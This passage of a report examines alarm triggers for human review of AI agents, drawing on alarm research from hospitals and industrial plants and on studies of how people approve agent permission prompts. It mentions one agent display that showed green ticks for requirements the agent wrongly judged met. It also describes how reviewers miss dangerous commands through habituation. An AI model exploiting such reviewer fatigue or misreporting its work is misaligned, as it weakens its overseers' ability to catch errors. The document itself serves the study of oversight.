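| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to report after a correct alarm | | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

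Students whose alarm sometimes missed problems responded as quickly when it sounded as students with the perfect alarm. Students whose alarm sometimes sounded falsely took about four times as long to respond. They still agreed with 93% of the correct alarms, apparently after checking the gauge, but they also agreed with 35% of the false ones.

The false alarms affected reliance too. This alarm never missed a failure, so students could have safely ignored the gauge until it sounded. Yet their tracking error before any alarm averaged 243, compared with 182 in the group with misses and between 98 and 131 in the other two. Perhaps false alarms made them distrust the whole system. But the alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so they may also have been checking the gauge in advance because they expected to judge an alarm. Dixon and colleagues doubt the second explanation because these students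 took longer to decide once the alarm came.

Wiczorek and colleagues tested whether the asymmetry persists when an alarm makes both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained it. A red or green cue before each image indicated whether the digit was likely to be there. The experimenters measured compliance and reliance by how far the students' criterion shifted from its level in blocks without cues.

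Students complied with red cues about equally whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. Their reliance on green cues, however, depended on how often red cues were right. With green cues right 90% of the time, students relaxed after a green cue when red cues were right 95% of the time, but a green cue did not change their criterion when red cues were right only 75% of the time.

One explanation for the asymmetry is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues made both equally visible by giving feedback after every image, and the asymmetry remained. They suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms. Someone supervising an agent gets much less feedback, since a wrong cancellation that the trigger missed may be discovered only when the customer complains. That person may therefore keep assuming that no alarm means no error, even if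 the trigger often misses errors.

People can also rely too much on an all-clear in cancer detection. In the computer-aided search experiments of *The message matters* (2024), participants missed more cancers when the software recommended no recall than when it recommended recall.

### Alarms that show how likely the danger is

A binary alarm discards most of the information in a score. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, has several levels, so a person can respond more strongly to more probable errors. Suppose 25 of the trigger's 125 alarms are high-level and 100 are low-level, with 15 justified alarms in each group. The reviewer from the first table would catch about 22 errors instead of 20, with slightly fewer wrong rejections. The gain would be larger for a reviewer short of time, who could find half of the flagged errors by examining only the 25 high-level alarms.

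Experiments have found less benefit than this might suggest. In an early test, people tracked a target while a coloured or spoken alarm indicated how likely a signal was on a second display. Automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks. But *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) tested student pilots and found that alerts with three levels were no better than alerts with two.

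Softer wording can't replace graded alarms, because calling every flagged case "likely" doesn't help people tell the strong alarms from the weak ones. In *The message matters*, the number of missed cancers overall did not differ significantly whether the software described a cancer as "present" or "likely". For an agent's trigger, graded levels would be useful only if the company had measured how often each one was right.

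### When an alarm is worse than none

In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students whose aid was prone to false alarms detected failures less well than students with no aid. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007) estimated the reliability below which an aid generally makes performance worse. They defined reliability as the share of cases in which the aid is right, whether it sounds an alarm or stays silent. They scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether the aid significantly helped or harmed performance, and fitted a line to the scores. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

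In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether its software that predicts aircraft conflicts was accurate enough. They used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance, and dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison without the aid. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated a crossover at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two studies found any harm, both from the same research group and with similar tasks, and without them there would be no crossover to estimate.

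Reliability is also misleading when errors are rare. The trigger in the first section's table is right about 885 of 1,000 steps, so its reliability is 88.5%. That is well above either crossover, even though three quarters of its alarms are false. A trigger that never fired would score 95%. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the conflict software, which passed their test if they counted every time it was correctly silent and failed if they counted none of them.

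An aid's precision did not predict whether it helped (the correlation was 0.18). In one visual search study, an aid with a precision of only 23% clearly improved performance. The number of tasks a person is doing may matter more. In the seven studies where the aided task was the only one, the aid helped in all 19 comparisons. Every harmful effect came from people doing several tasks at once. A trigger with many false alarms might therefore help someone whose only job is to review the agent, but be worse than no trigger for someone it interrupts in other work.

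False alarms were not always more harmful than misses, even when people had several tasks to do. In a study by Wickens and Colcombe, student pilots had to control a simulated flight while watching for traffic. An alert that gave four false alarms for every miss improved both their accuracy and their flying.

### From students to experts

The laboratory alarms were also right much more often than a token-level trigger would be. Wiczorek and colleagues' cues had sensitivities of 1.93 and 3.03, equivalent to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.98, whereas most token scores for agents are well below 0.75. The students gave the cues too little weight and did worse than if they had always followed them. A reviewer's own judgement should add more when the trigger is much weaker. But signals were present in half of the trials in both this experiment and Dixon and colleagues', so neither tested how people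 respond when only 5% or 10% of alarms are correct.

Professionals differ from students in training, in what they stand to lose, and in having months rather than an hour to learn how an alarm behaves. The radiologists' results suggest that expertise doesn't remove the effect of rarity. In one study in Rein and colleagues' collection, certified air traffic controllers did moderately better with an aid whose alerts were right 75% of the time. An aid that raised no false alarms but missed a third of the conflicts made almost no difference.

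In the two-detector model, a reviewer's skill can offset much of the effect of low precision. At a precision of 10%, raising the reviewer's sensitivity from 2 to 3 increases the share of flagged errors they catch from 46% to 78%. Sensitivity also depends on the evidence, so showing the reviewer the customer's earlier orders could raise it without changing the trigger.

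## Alarm systems in hospitals and industrial plants

Hospitals and industrial plants, where a missed alarm can injure someone, have years of experience with alarms that go to trained staff. Hospitals keep especially detailed records because their software often logs both the alert and the response.

### Medication alerts and overrides

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order against the patient's record and may interrupt with a warning, for example that the patient is allergic to a related drug. The doctor can change the order or override the alert by dismissing it and going ahead. This alert resembles a trigger for human review of an agent more closely than any other hospital alarm does, because it appears just before a specific action and one click lets the action proceed.

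Doctors override most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. A high override rate doesn't prove harm, because doctors are right to override a mistaken alert. Fifteen of the studies also report how many overrides were appropriate. Pharmacists or physicians usually judged this afterwards by comparing the patient's chart with published guidelines. The table gives the lowest and highest figures from the individual studies.

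| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

Most overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate. The figures for interaction and kidney-function alerts vary too much to support any general conclusion, and part of the variation probably comes from the reviewers. In two studies done in intensive care units in the same year, reviewers judged 82% of interaction overrides appropriate in one and none in the other. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, but each study had its own criteria.

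Doctors may be missing most of the alerts that matter even when most of their overrides are appropriate. In a study included in the review, Straichman and colleagues found that doctors overrode 96.2% of alerts and that 84.5% of the overrides were appropriate. At those rates, out of 1,000 alerts, doctors accepted 38 and overrode 962, about 149 of them inappropriately. If all 38 deserved acceptance, the doctors made the right decision on 85% of alerts but acted on only 38 of the 187 justified ones, or 20%. The reviewer's catch rate in the cost rule for an agent's trigger would be 20%, not 85%.

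There is little evidence on how often overrides harm patients. Five of the 23 studies looked at adverse drug events, and according to Poly and colleagues, all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 69 articles on allergy alerts and found only one that reported patient outcomes. In that study, overridden allergy alerts seldom led to an adverse event. The two findings are compatible, because an inappropriate override can raise a patient's risk several times over and still rarely cause an injury.

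*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) suggests that some doctors have stopped judging drug allergy alerts one by one. The study analysed all 101,492 such alerts that prescribers at one Alabama hospital received in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% they had received it after someone recorded the allergy.

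Prescribers seem to have overridden many of these alerts without weighing them, so the figures may overstate how many were unnecessary. A doctor who weighed each alert would presumably override more often when the patient had taken the drug before, but the rates were almost identical, at 98.9% with an earlier dose and 98.8% without one. The severity of the recorded reaction also made little difference, with prescribers overriding 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they often see an alert coming and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default option. Masud and colleagues estimate that the software could suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts, though they want more research on whether this would be safe.

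### Overload or desensitisation

Alert fatigue could have two causes. One is overload, where people receive so many uninformative alerts that they can't pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, where each alert loses its effect as people get used to it. A company with overloaded reviewers should send them fewer alerts, whereas desensitised reviewers might respond better if the alerts changed in appearance.

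In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,203 alerts about drug allergies and interactions. The median clinician received 4,227 reminders a year and accepted 19.4% of them, while the median acceptance rate for drug alerts was 0.0%.

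To test for overload, the researchers compared clinicians who received many reminders with those who received few. They couldn't check a million alerts by hand, so they counted a reminder as probably uninformative if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were such repeats.

| Measure (median clinician) | Reminders accepted by clinicians below the median | Reminders accepted by clinicians above the median |
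|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit (3.2) | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats (26.2%) | 25.4% | 17.0% |
| Patients per year (790) | 21.7% | 20.7% |
| Visits per year (1,357) | 20.6% | 21.8% |

The rate at which clinicians accepted reminders varied with the number of reminders and the share that were repeats, but not with workload. After adjustment for the other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats with a 10% lower rate.

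A 30% drop is large enough to cancel the benefit of the additional reminder. Suppose a clinician sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit. With four reminders, the rate falls to 14%, and the clinician accepts 0.56 per visit. Around the median, then, one more reminder adds work without adding any accepted reminders. (This compares different clinicians, so it doesn't prove that the same person would respond this way. Clinicians with more reminders may also have had patients with more complicated needs.)

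Clinicians usually responded to a repeated alert the same way they had the first time. When they had overridden a reminder once, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats. For drug alerts, the figure was 99.9%.

Ancker and colleagues found little evidence of desensitisation. If people get used to an alert, acceptance should start high and then decline. They could follow only six new reminders for long enough to check, and only one showed that pattern, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. Acceptance of that reminder probably fell because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

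Six reminders are weak evidence against desensitisation, especially among clinicians who already received thousands of alerts a year and may have been used to alerts in general. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised study of alerts inviting doctors to enrol patients in a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Both mechanisms may therefore be real, but the evidence for overload is broader. In another study they cite, the number of non-critical alerts arriving at the same time was the only factor associated with wrongly overriding warnings about the blood thinner warfarin. A randomised trial of public health messages found that each additional message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. Some research is evidence against overload, including a systematic review that found no relationship across studies between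 the number of alerts and the override rate.

Nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts more than four times as often as physicians did, after adjustment for how ill their patients were, though both groups accepted fewer than 1%. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology and follow guidelines more closely. Likewise, reviewers who know less about an agent's task may accept more of its alarms.

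*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors who worked in hospitals across Australia. They described alerts they didn't notice, alerts they noticed but only skimmed, and alerts that took too much effort to interpret. Fewer alarms might help with the first two problems, but an alarm that is hard to interpret needs better information.

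### Bedside monitors

Monitors in intensive care sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, blood pressure, breathing or oxygen level leaves a set range, or when software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

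Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythm problems against the patient's other signals and medical records. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false, which gives a precision of 11.2%. Some false alarms started when a patient brushed their teeth, and others came from how the software read the heart's electrical signal. A weak signal in some of the seven available recordings could make the software undercount heartbeats even when another recording showed them clearly. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors use all the available recordings.

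An alarm can also be accurate and still not need a response. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment. Token-level triggers have the same problem when they flag uncertainty that is only about wording.

The hospital's own settings caused part of the problem. The manufacturer's default for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, was a silent message, but the hospital had changed it to an audible alarm. Patients with persistent atrial fibrillation then set off alarms for a condition the staff already knew about. Drew and colleagues recommend an alarm only when atrial fibrillation starts or stops.

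Too many alarms can contribute to a patient's death. Drew and colleagues describe a patient at a well-known medical center whose monitor sounded several low heart rate alarms before a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed 100 patients and 38 nurses at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia for 551 hours to study response times to alarms. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms required action. That is about 21 alarms an hour at each bedside, with one requiring action every 11 hours. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) also gives an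 average of more than ten minutes, while the hospital's summary gives seven.

That summary, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, adds that nurses took under a minute on average to respond to the alarms that called for action. Fifty alarms is a small sample, but the difference is so large that the nurses were probably not ignoring alarms indiscriminately. They also responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, and faster when no family member was with the child. They seem to have used the type of alarm and what they knew about the patient to decide which alarms could wait.

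Nurses with less than a year of experience responded faster than their colleagues, and response times grew slightly with each hour of a shift. Both patterns could reflect a gradual loss of trust in the alarms, but experienced nurses may also be better at judging alarms, and fatigue may slow responses later in a shift. The hospital does not include the number of recent false alarms in its list of factors.

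An agent's reviewer can be selective in this way only if the alarm contains enough information. A nurse down the corridor knows which patient the alarm is for and what kind of alarm it is. If a message gives only a step's uncertainty score, such as 0.81, the reviewer can't tell what the agent is about to do or what the uncertainty was about.

### Predicting sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Like a token-level trigger, the model compares a single score with a threshold.

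Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model in 2021 on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It issued alerts for nearly 7,000 patients, but only 12% of the alerts were correct. Its AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The researchers didn't dispute Epic's analysis, but they thought its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes, was imprecise and not useful to doctors.

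Many of the correct alerts were also redundant. Only 183 patients had sepsis, set off an alert and had not received antibiotics in time, so about one alert in 38 was useful. Tests of agent triggers rarely count redundant alarms separately, but an alarm adds nothing if the agent was about to ask the customer anyway.

Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.83 for the original model in outside tests, which means it performed slightly worse than chance in at least one hospital.

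Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each health system, they set the threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

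| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision, counted per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version was better than the original at every site, and its AUROC was far higher than most token scores have achieved on agents. Yet at least 74% of its alarms were false. The share of visits with sepsis was close to the 5% share of bad steps in the first section's example. Sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth than at Oregon, so MetroHealth had lower precision despite having the highest AUROC.

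The last two rows describe the same alerts, counted differently. Precision per visit is the share of visits with an alert in which the patient developed sepsis at any time during the stay. The bottom row counts every score above the threshold as a separate alert, which is correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours, so precision is only 3% to 5%. For agents, results for whole runs and for single steps can differ in the same way.

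The threshold row shows the risk of copying another organization's settings. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while the thresholds that caught the same share at the other sites ranged from 29 to 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases, probably far more.

Wong and colleagues also simulated a rule that silences further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first one. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision remained low. They didn't study whether the model saves lives.

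### What happens when hospitals cut alerts

If unneeded alerts make people miss important ones, removing the unneeded ones should improve how people respond to the rest. Few studies test this well. In one study that Ancker and colleagues cite, a children's hospital turned off irrelevant drug interaction alerts, and the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%, so the share they accepted doubled to 14%.

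That doubling could happen without any improvement in attention. Suppose pharmacists accept 70 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removes 500 that they always override. The acceptance rate rises from 7% to 14%, even though pharmacists respond to the remaining alerts as they did before. To show that attention improved, a study would have to compare responses to the same kinds of alert before and after the change.

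*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) examined prescriptions instead of override rates. A hospital removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 alerts a month, and found no significant change in what physicians prescribed, so the removed alerts had apparently done little good. The study also gives no evidence that physicians paid more attention to the remaining alerts. In the accompanying survey, 76% of physicians said that alerts were helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by their number and 55% admitted to dismissing them unread.

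So hospitals can probably remove many alerts without affecting care, which saves staff time and annoys them less. The evidence that it makes staff pay attention to the important alerts again is much weaker, and none of these studies measured harm to patients.

Another way to get a response is to make the alert harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes hospital software that flagged problem prescriptions at one of three levels.

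| Level | Prescriptions flagged | Prescriptions stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |

Reminders made up 42% of the alerts but about 1% of the stopped prescriptions, so the hospital would have lost very little by turning them off. Pharmacists put the more serious problems at the higher levels, and doctors might have taken those more seriously anyway, so how forcefully the software interrupts does not fully explain the differences between levels.

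Blocking an action has risks. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a systematic review, describes an alert that was almost impossible to override and caused clinically important delays in treatment. The review also found that randomised trials support only alerts that interrupt the doctor. Studies of passive alerts, which appear on screen without interrupting, all reported positive results, but none was randomised.

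### Alarm rules in industrial plants

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations had a similar problem after they computerized their control rooms. Engineers used to add an alarm by installing a light and wiring it to a panel. In a computer system, they could add one by typing in a limit, so plants ended up with thousands.

This contributed to an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. Lightning started a fire that morning and disturbed several parts of the plant. A valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Operators kept pumping flammable liquid into the vessel for hours. The liquid overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas, and a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries, and repairs cost about £48 million.

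Britain's Health and Safety Executive published its investigation, *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, in 1997. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The investigators found that there were too many alarms, that they were poorly prioritized, and that the control room's displays didn't help the operators understand what was happening across the plant. The operators needed to see that liquid was going into a vessel and not coming out, and more alarms would not have helped them do that.

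An association of industrial equipment users published the alarm guide EEMUA 191 in 1999. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009 and the international standard IEC 62682 in 2014. All three are based on the rule that an alarm must require a timely response from the operator. If the operator has nothing to do, the event may belong in a log or on a display, but it shouldn't be an alarm.

Plants apply the rule in a review called rationalisation. A team of operators and engineers goes through every alarm and records its cause, the consequences of not responding, what the operator should do, and how much time there is to do it. The team deletes alarms that don't require the operator to do anything. It prioritises the rest by their consequences and the time available, and aims to give only about 5% of alarms the highest priority.

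The standards also limit how many alarms each operator should receive. The following benchmarks from EEMUA 191 are long-term averages for a plant running normally.

| Average rate per operator | Assessment |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Probably too demanding |
| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Less than one every ten minutes | Very likely acceptable |

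Under the guide, up to ten alarms in the ten minutes after a major disturbance is manageable, and more than 100 is clearly excessive. The operators at Milford Haven received alarms at a rate of 250 per ten minutes. The guide's limits come largely from industry experience rather than experiments, so they are rough estimates of what people can handle.

At one alarm every ten minutes, a reviewer gets 48 in an eight-hour shift. The trigger in the first section's example fires on 12.5% of steps, so one reviewer could cover 384 steps, or about 19 runs of 20 steps each. A company whose agent handles 1,000 such runs a day would need more than 50 reviewers. People who only review could probably handle more alarms than an operator who is also running a plant, but even at one alarm every two minutes the company would need more than ten reviewers.

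A team could also apply rationalisation to an agent before choosing a threshold, by asking for each tool what a reviewer should do when the model's uncertainty is high. If the uncertain tokens are in an order number, the reviewer can look at the customer's earlier orders or have the agent request the address. If they are in the wording of a greeting, the reviewer has nothing to do, so the trigger shouldn't score them. Under the plant rules, an alarm's priority would depend on the damage a wrong action could do and the time left to stop it, not on the size of the uncertainty score.

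Milford Haven also shows that one fault can set off hundreds of alarms when operators have the least time. If a fault on the shop's website duplicates every order, the trigger will fire on one cancellation after another, and a reviewer who takes them one at a time may be slow to notice the common cause. The software should group similar alarms and report a sudden rise in their number as a single problem.

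### Applying this to the review of agents

A doctor who gets a medication alert has just decided to order the drug, which may make them reluctant to change their mind. The doctor also often knows something the software doesn't, such as that the patient has taken the drug safely before, so many overrides are correct. An agent's reviewer has no decision of their own to defend and may know less about the case than the agent, which has read the whole conversation. High override rates among doctors therefore don't predict how often reviewers will wrongly approve an agent's action. The effect of alert volume seems more likely to apply to reviewers, since it appeared with reminders, drug alerts and public health messages.

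Staff in hospitals and plants also vary in how soon they learn whether an alarm was right. A nurse who walks into the room and finds a child playing knows at once that the alarm was false. Nurses learn from this feedback to distrust the monitor, but they also learn which alarms to take seriously, and their fast response to the alarms that mattered suggests they learn this well. Reviewers of agents get much less feedback, so they may lose trust more slowly than nurses, but they will also have little chance to learn which alarms deserve attention.

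A company can supply some of that feedback by copying the method of the override studies. Each week, an expert could take a random sample of the flagged cases that reviewers approved, look at how each turned out, and judge whether the approval was right. The company could then estimate the reviewers' catch rate, which the approval rate alone doesn't show, by combining these judgments with the number of justified rejections, as in the calculation from Straichman's figures.

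Repeated alarms are easy to reduce. If a reviewer has approved the cancellation of order 5182, the agent's refund for that order shouldn't trigger another review, provided the amount matches. But a correct cancellation last week is little evidence that today's is correct, whereas a patient who has tolerated codeine will probably tolerate it again.

Hospital and plant alarms differ from an agent's trigger most in what happens when nobody responds. A bedside monitor doesn't treat the patient, and a plant usually keeps running after an alarm, so ignoring either alarm can lead directly to harm. An agent's trigger holds the action until someone approves it, so an ignored trigger leaves the customer waiting, which is usually the smaller harm.

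The shop loses this protection when a reviewer clicks "approve" without reading, just as a doctor overrides an alert. For the few actions where an error would be very costly, the shop could require a second person's approval or make the reviewer type the order number, as hospitals do with mandatory alerts. Either step would also slow down every correct action of that kind.

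## How people review the actions of AI agents

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August the rate had risen to 97%. Anthropic took this as a sign that many users were approving by reflex, but when most requests are safe, careful users also approve most of them.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and two users each reject 30, giving both an approval rate of 97%. The first reads every request and rejects all ten dangerous ones, along with 20 harmless ones that look odd. The second rejects 30 at random and usually catches none of the dangerous ones.

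Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, so they don't approve every request. But people have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. A user may reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, while few people have a preference about a command that lists files. A plan also comes in plain language before the agent starts work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin their oversight while they configure the agent and plan the task.

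Approval rates also leave out the prompts that users have turned off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts off. These users may still be supervising the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites usage records in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

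### One dangerous command per session

Testing reviewers' attention directly requires planting errors for them to catch. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

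With this many testers, chance could shift the result by only about two percentage points either way, but the set-up may have shifted it by much more. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, which made them easier to spot than an error such as a wrong order number would be.

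The decline over a session is weaker evidence than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. If the number of earlier prompts depended on how a tester worked, those who clicked through quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often, and they would have missed more dangerous commands at any point in the session. Anthropic also used the experiment to justify replacing most prompts with an automated classifier, so it had an interest in a low human score. In March, it had conceded that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for users who review every action carefully.

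Catch rates this low would change the cost calculation for the kettle cancellation, where an error costs $30 and a review costs $1.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Pause when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| 67% (the earlier assumption) | 5% |
| 17% | 20% |
| 13.6% | 25% |
| 5% | 67% |

At 13.6%, the trigger from the first section, whose alarms are right 24% of the time, would no longer quite pay for its reviews.

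### What developers say they check

Developers' own accounts suggest that they review some permission requests more carefully than others. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they looked more closely when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Nurses also pay more attention to some bedside alarms than to others.

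Selective review can still miss risky actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading passwords or other secrets. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven kinds without close review more often than other developers did. These results are self-reported, and the survey can't show why the groups differ.

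Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four kinds of action, including destructive commands, without careful scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Most permission prompts in commercial products instead show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

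*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them and uninformative prompts in 31. In one of those 31, the user was prompted to approve `python3 setup.py`, a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

Reviews of finished code show a similar trend over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. They may have learned which changes to trust, but the drop in comments suggests that they also inspected less.

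### Reviewers who check and still miss the error

Putting more effort into a review helps only if the reviewer checks the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each worked on six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed its tests in two, and passed its tests but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

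Most of these misses happened even though participants had checked the agent's work. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, but the extra check was often generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In one task, the agent's code for a running bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, since the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

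Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the result still supports telling reviewers how their past approvals turned out.

Better displays have had less effect. In the last of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged answers from a web-browsing agent, half of which were wrong. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people.

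The reported averages imply that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the whole gain came from participants no longer rejecting correct answers. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the other. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent assessed as met, even when that assessment was wrong.

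Reviewers in these two studies caught far more errors than Anthropic's testers but spent minutes on each case. At four minutes each, the 125 alarms in the first section's example would take more than eight hours to review.

### Fewer and better-chosen prompts

Claude Code did not base its prompts to users on the model's uncertainty. People might review actions more carefully if a trigger interrupted them less often and was right more often. None of the studies here used token probabilities to decide when to ask a person, so the evidence on this is indirect.

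Showing people fewer prompts may not be enough. Even testers who were shown the dangerous command early in their session missed it about 83% of the time. But they would still have expected most prompts to be safe, and a more precise trigger could change that expectation.

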